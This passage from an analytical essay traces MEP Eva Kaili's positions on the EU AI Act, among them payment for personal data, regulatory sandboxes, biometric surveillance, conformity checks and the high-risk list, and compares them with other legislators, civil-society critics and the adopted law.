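Kaili wanted people to be able to choose between refusing companies their data and being rewarded for it. This was the most unusual part of her programme, and it seems to have come from her work on blockchain. In her 2017 article, she predicted an era in which users would own and manage their data. In the draft motion *Distributed ledger technologies and blockchains*, Kaili (2018) wrote that the technology could give citizens "ownership" of their data. A later amendment on AI and robotics included a request for the Commission to explore rewarding citizens for their data with digital tokens.

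The European Parliament changed "ownership" to "control" in its final resolution, *Distributed ledger technologies and blockchains* (2018). The change matters because an owner can sell something permanently, whereas under the GDPR a person who consents to the use of their data can later withdraw that consent.

Her other proposals relied more on letting consumers refuse uses of their data than on payment. In a December 2019 article for The Parliament Magazine, she urged care in the use of data. Parltrack's *18 Amendments of Eva KAILI related to 2020/2018(INL)*, from May 2020, includes a call for digital products that protect privacy by default. Under her proposals, companies could not pass data to others for different commercial uses without the consumer's explicit consent.

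Paying people for their data is harder to defend, because poorer people would have more reason to sell and companies can often use data from those who sell to infer things about similar people who refuse. Kaili addressed a related problem when she called for a right to an offline life, without discrimination against people who have no data on record. She did not say who would set the price or what a person's data might be worth, and the AI Act contains no scheme for such payments.

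### Sandboxes for blockchain and for AI

Her support for regulatory sandboxes also began with blockchain. In the CoinDesk article, dated 14 December 2017, she wrote that regulators "must be generous with a new technology" and gave sandboxes as an example. Her draft motion the following month did not mention them. The resolution that the Parliament adopted in October 2018 mentioned them only for initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling digital tokens. She was responsible for the text as rapporteur, though another member may have added the paragraph on sandboxes.

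The amendments on AI and robotics contain a passage very similar to one in the resolution on blockchain. The resolution proposes a database of coin offerings with their "characteristics and taxonomy", leading to a model framework for sandboxes, a code of conduct and standards. The AI amendment proposes a database of AI applications with their "characteristics and taxonomy", followed by sandboxes, a code of conduct, standards and hackathons. Someone evidently adapted one text from the other, which suggests that Kaili, or whoever drafted the AI amendment, took the idea from finance without much thought about what AI would need.

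Kaili continued to support AI sandboxes in a small way. The European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021) contains amendments to the AIDA report from December of that year. Three that she signed with colleagues keep calls for AI sandboxes. A fourth rewrites one of the same paragraphs and drops the call, so sandboxes cannot have been a priority for her. In the same document, members of the Left group warned that sandboxes would exempt companies from data-protection rules during testing, while a group of liberals wanted them to be an unregulated space. Her amendments took neither position. In March 2022 she and Hristov gave their proposed AI agency the job of writing guidelines for sandboxes.

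No speech, interview or article can be found in which Kaili discusses AI sandboxes. She did not mention them when Kratsios asked how the EU could encourage innovation, though that was an obvious opportunity.

Under the adopted Act, a company using a sandbox first agrees on a plan with a national authority. It then develops and tests its system for a limited time, sometimes under real-world conditions, while the authority advises it on meeting the Act's requirements. Afterwards the authority writes a report that the company can use in its conformity assessment. The company remains liable if it harms anyone, but it cannot be fined under the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) recorded criticism of the Commission's draft over liability, differences between countries and the overlap with data-protection law,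 and these terms address part of that criticism.

The best evidence for sandboxes still comes from finance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traces them to British financial regulation in 2016 and cites studies suggesting that they reduced legal uncertainty and raised venture investment. Regulators may have admitted the more promising companies, which would explain some of the investment. AI is also a harder case, because a payments start-up may deal mainly with one financial regulator, whereas a company that makes hiring software has to comply with the AI Act, the GDPR and employment law.

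There is much less evidence on AI sandboxes. FARI's *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025) reviewed existing AI sandboxes and similar projects, but before the Act required any member state to have one. Spain ran a pilot, and its government said in a presentation that the Act "provides legal certainty and is innovation friendly", much as Kaili did. The appliedAI Institute's *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?* is more cautious. It calls the idea that sandboxes are a "compliance booster" a misconception and recommends them as a way for regulators and companies to learn. The AI and robotics amendment was close to this view, since it presented sandboxes as a way to help produce standards and a code of conduct.

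The Act's sandboxes could also recreate the fragmentation that worried Kaili. If national authorities give different advice, companies may choose the most lenient authority, and a start-up that follows Spanish guidance may find that authorities in another country interpret the same article differently. The Act makes the Commission responsible for setting common rules, rather than an agency of the kind she and Hristov proposed.

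## How her position compared with the Act's negotiators and its critics

Kaili's view that good rules build trust, and that trust helps companies, was common in the Parliament. When the lead committees began work in January 2022, Benifei said that safe AI that respects rights would "stimulate trust among citizens". Tudorache wanted to balance protecting rights with boosting competitiveness, according to the European Parliament. In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) studied the transcripts of two AIDA hearings and found that members saw AI as both a risk and a source of innovation. Kaili and her colleagues are hard to tell apart on these general points, but they differ on narrower questions, such as whether police may scan faces in a railway station.

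Axel Voss of Germany and Eva Maydell of Bulgaria, both members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), put more weight on innovation than Kaili did. Voss drafted AIDA's final report, and Maydell drafted ITRE's opinion on the Act. Maydell and Kaili sat on the same two committees but disagreed, most clearly about enforcement.

Civil-society organisations pushed in the opposite direction. On 30 November 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement on the draft. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), the version posted by Amnesty International, gives the number as 114, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives it as EDRi and 119 others.

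### Risk levels or rights

Kaili told Kratsios that people were receiving the Commission's draft as "a balanced proposal", and she welcomed its risk-based approach. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that later helped draft the joint statement, had rejected that approach a few months before the draft came out. Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* argues that risk assessment suits a company weighing its own operational risks. Under an AI law, the company would instead weigh its interests against other people's rights, and it would gain by finding the risk low. Any dangerous system classed as low-risk would then escape oversight. Access Now also thought that no safeguard could make some uses acceptable, so calling them "high-risk" was a mistake.

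Its alternative was a mandatory human rights impact assessment for every application, public or private, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to develop or use the system. Kaili's earlier amendments on AI and robotics contained a similar requirement for most decision-making algorithms.

Access Now also criticised a study STOA commissioned on AI and the GDPR, because the study favoured preventing harm through organisational and technical measures over granting individual entitlements. Kaili chaired STOA, but the study does not necessarily reflect her views.

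The usual reply is that risk levels keep duties proportionate. Parltrack's *Activities of Samira RAFAELA related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes the Commission's Recital 14, which would match the rules to "the intensity and scope of the risks". If every application needed a full assessment, the maker of a spam filter would do much the same paperwork as the maker of a system that flags people for welfare fraud, which would cost a lot and protect few people. Access Now could answer with its own example of software that guesses gender from faces. Many people consider such software trivial, but it systematically misclassifies transgender people.

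The reply seems right about companies' duties, but it is no argument against giving people rights, because a law can base those duties on risk and still let anyone complain. By August 2021 Access Now had moved closer to this position. Its *Submission to the European Commission's Consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the draft "a workable framework" that needed significant changes. After that, the dispute was mostly about what to change.

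### Biometric identification in public

Benifei took a position on facial recognition before Kaili did. EU Reporter's *Resistance to biometric mass surveillance is growing* reports that at a debate in late September 2021, he supported the Commission's ban on live identification but thought its exceptions too wide. He said the technology could "lead to massive abuses" under governments that might not fully respect the rule of law. On 6 October the Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution against police use of biometric data for mass surveillance in public. In the interview that Scale AI posted the same day, Kaili still treated a complete ban as an open question.

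The joint statement asked for a ban on remote biometric identification in public that covered everyone, not only police, and applied to recorded footage as well as live cameras. It would have removed all the exceptions and stopped companies from selling systems that they could reasonably foresee someone using in a prohibited way.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute based in the UK and Brussels, made similar demands in *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022) and extended them to private and online spaces. One reason was that Clearview AI's service, which lets police match faces against images scraped from the internet, would count as "post" identification and so fall outside the Commission's ban. If legislators refused a complete ban, the institute wanted anyone seeking to use such a system to have to pass a strict proportionality test, and the authorities to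 publish each decision to allow it.

Ada published its recommendations on 31 March 2022, the date on Kaili and Hristov's amendments in ITRE. On paper, the two members were by then close to the critics, since their amendments also removed the exceptions and covered private operators. The main difference was that the amendments targeted large-scale surveillance, whereas the critics wanted to ban identification itself, even in a search for one person.

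Kaili may have discussed these questions with Carly Kind, Ada's director, five months earlier. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Colloquium with Eva Kaili* (2021) lists both as speakers at Oxford on 28 October 2021 on the Commission's proposal, but does not record what either said.

The co-rapporteurs took longer to agree on biometric recognition, so they left it out of their draft report of April 2022, according to IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*. EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* still expected a stronger position later, partly because Benifei publicly favoured a ban. In June, 177 members supported a stronger ban than the Commission's, and 24 of them tabled amendments for a complete one, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance*. Parltrack lists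 five amendments by Kaili in the lead committees, none of them on biometric recognition, so if the list is complete, she was not among the 24.

By October 2022 Tudorache had joined Benifei in proposing a ban without exceptions that also covered recorded footage, according to The Good Lobby's *Biometric mass surveillance*. At an undated event before the Parliament settled its position, Benifei promised to do his best to get "a complete ban" that included private spaces. His remarks in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* show that he knew the governments disagreed. In May 2023 Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears* listed the EPP and liberals from Tudorache's own group among those with doubts about the proposed bans.

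The lead committees still voted that month to ban all live identification in public. They allowed police to search recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. After the full Parliament backed a similar text in June, EDRi called the text "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act*. Kaili's amendment and the Parliament's position therefore went in the same direction, but by then she had been out of the debate for six months.

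### Who checks high-risk systems

Some of the earliest criticism of self-assessment came from a meeting of STOA's own International Advisory Board on 24 June 2021. *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Boucher and Pierer, 2021) reports that participants broadly supported the proposal but saw a possible conflict of interest when providers assess their own systems. Some pointed out that companies might refuse to show authorities their data and algorithms without guarantees. Some thought the solution was a market of independent auditors, who could check compliance and keep the companies' secrets. Participants also worried that national enforcement would be uneven.

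The report names no speakers, so none of these opinions can be attributed to Kaili. But her list of coming debates in October was similar and included self-assessment, access to source code, and national or European inspections. As STOA's chair, she probably knew what the board had discussed. She did not mention independent auditors to Kratsios, and the amendment she signed in March 2022 proposed a European agency instead.

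Maydell had already said, in an interview with the German political foundation KAS before the Commission's proposal, that the EPP did not want an agency to help enforce the rules. She herself preferred that existing regulators work together, including those for consumer protection, competition, telecoms and data protection, because AI affects more than one field. This would use expertise that a new agency would need years to build. It would work less well for uses such as hiring software, which several regulators could each regard as mainly someone else's job. An agency of the kind Kaili and Hristov proposed would at least make one body responsible.

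The critics thought the Commission's proposed checks were misdirected, or at least insufficient. A provider cannot foresee everything its customers will do with a product, so the joint statement asked that organisations assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and publish the results in a public database. It also asked that affected people be able to seek a remedy and that complaints from public-interest groups trigger investigations. The statement noted that the Commission expected each country's supervisory authority to need only one to 25 full-time staff.

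Ada wanted organisations using high-risk systems to evaluate the systems' effects regularly. It argued that a facial recognition system can pass a bias test in a laboratory and still discriminate on the street. Kaili's remark that "you cannot just have one check" fits this proposal, but she spoke to Kratsios about checks by companies and authorities and did not mention complaints from the people affected.

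Benifei supported part of the critics' case. In the committee debate of 11 May 2022, he said he would ask for an impact assessment that took better account of vulnerable groups, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. The co-rapporteurs' draft made it easier for people to seek redress and gave the European AI Board a stronger role. EDRi welcomed the right to complain but objected that the draft included no right to an explanation.

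### How long the high-risk list should be

Several participants in STOA's advisory board meeting disliked the use of lists altogether. They expected the list of high-risk uses to become outdated quickly and leave the EU constantly catching up, so they suggested general criteria instead. Some added that low-risk but very frequent uses, such as targeted content, could together do as much harm as a high-risk use. Others said the draft missed discrimination outside "critical" fields. Another suggestion, made 17 months before ChatGPT came out, was that the Commission was missing a chance to address general-purpose AI by focusing on specific applications.

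The joint statement proposed keeping the lists but letting the Commission change all of them. Under the draft, the Commission could add high-risk uses only within eight existing headings, and it could not update the bans or the transparency duties. The organisations also asked for new headings on health care and insurance, and for predictive analysis of migration to count as high-risk.

Kaili and Hristov's amendments four months later overlapped with these demands. They would have let the Commission update the bans and classified systems that predict health outcomes as high-risk. Kaili and Hristov may have taken both ideas from the statement, though the gaps they addressed were fairly obvious. Kaili's later proposal to treat online advertising systems as high-risk also partly addressed the concern about cumulative harms.

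Ada objected instead to the draft's reliance on "intended purpose". It gave the example of pattern-recognition software that can tell types of bread apart and can also identify cancerous cells. Ada therefore wanted the law to consider any reasonably foreseeable purpose. Kaili's test, which was based on why someone designed an application, would have the same problem as the Commission's, because the software may have been designed to tell types of bread apart.

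The co-rapporteurs also added predictive policing to the bans (European Parliament, 2022) because they thought it violated the presumption of innocence. Their new high-risk uses included systems that influence how people vote, systems for children and systems that write informative or scientific articles. In a joint response published by AlgorithmWatch, civil-society groups credited them with making the high-risk list easier to update. But Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft report* (2022) objected that the other two lists remained closed, and that the co-rapporteurs had added no biometric or migration systems to the high-risk uses in Annex III.

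Tudorache defended a broad definition of AI, arguing that a narrow one would leave gaps. In the same debate, he assured developers of general-purpose systems that they would face no regulatory burden, which turned out to be wrong. Voss warned against hindering AI and wanted the law to focus more on autonomous systems. That focus would probably have excluded many tools that only rank or score people for a human decision-maker.

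In July 2023 Maydell argued for regulating by underlying principles rather than targeting the "next big thing", according to EuroTech's *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023). Some of the advisory board had wanted something similar, although they were mainly worried about gaps in protection rather than burdensome regulation, her main concern.

### Relief for small firms

There was less open disagreement about small firms. Benifei promised in January 2022 to focus especially on them, and Kaili said the Act would not burden those that caused no harm. AIDA's final report, published as the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), warned against "unjustified barriers" for European companies, particularly start-ups. Voss drafted the report and the committee amended it. It also refers to UNESCO's recommendation, as Kaili and her colleagues had requested.

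Maydell's most specific contribution was an exemption for research, which ITRE adopted in June 2022. The exemption helps small companies while they develop a product, but not once they put it on sale. In September 2023 she said the law should not be "so burdensome or so uninviting" that investors avoid Europe, according to MLex's *EU’s draft Artificial Intelligence Act sparks lawmaker’s push for innovation and investment* (2023).

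The harder question was whether small firms should be exempt from duties that large ones have. The Commission had exempted small providers that used their own AI for credit scoring. According to Rosenauer's summary for the consultancy PwC, *The Draft Report for the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the co-rapporteurs proposed deleting this exemption. Deleting it seems right, because someone who is wrongly refused a loan is no better off if the lender is small. The civil-society statement did not cover relief for small firms. Its only mention of them was a request that they have a say in setting technical standards.

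Sandboxes were the most popular form of help and the least developed. Many of the advisory board's participants liked the idea but thought the Commission had not adequately explained how sandboxes would work. The co-rapporteurs had not settled the subject by April 2022 and left it out of their draft.

### Which side prevailed

**Biometric identification.** The governments largely won, and the proposals from Kaili and Hristov, from Benifei and from the critics all failed. The adopted Act keeps the Commission's ban on police use of live biometric identification in public, with the same three kinds of exception. Negotiators narrowed the exceptions by cutting the list of crimes from 32 to 16 and raising the maximum sentence a crime must carry from at least three years to at least four. Police can also search recorded footage for a suspect, usually with approval from a judge or another authority,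 and the ban still does not cover private operators.

On the day the Parliament adopted the Act, Benifei said his group had defended fundamental rights "without making any concessions", according to EU Reporter's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality*. The achievements he listed included limits on crime prediction and emotion recognition, but not limits on facial recognition in public, where the Parliament had conceded a great deal.

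The Act kept the Commission's preference for self-assessment of high-risk systems. Even providers of biometric systems can assess their own systems if they fully apply the EU's harmonised standards. There is no licensing agency, so the result is closer to Maydell's position than to Kaili's. The critics won important additions. Public bodies and some companies, including lenders and insurers, must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a suspected breach, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them.

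The outcome on the high-risk list was mixed. The final list is longer than the Commission's and includes systems meant to influence elections and systems that price life and health insurance. But a provider whose product does not profile people can decide that it is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Voss and Maydell had more reason than the critics to welcome this, since the company makes the first judgement. The Commission still cannot add new headings to the list, and only a new law can add a ban. General-purpose models have their own chapter, as some of STOA's advisers might have wished.

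Benifei and Kaili had asked for help for small firms without a general exemption, and they mostly got it. Small firms have priority access to sandboxes, normally free of charge, and can use simplified technical documentation. The Act no longer includes the credit-scoring exemption. The most valuable relief may be the lower limit on fines. A large company that breaks the main high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm, the limit is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000.
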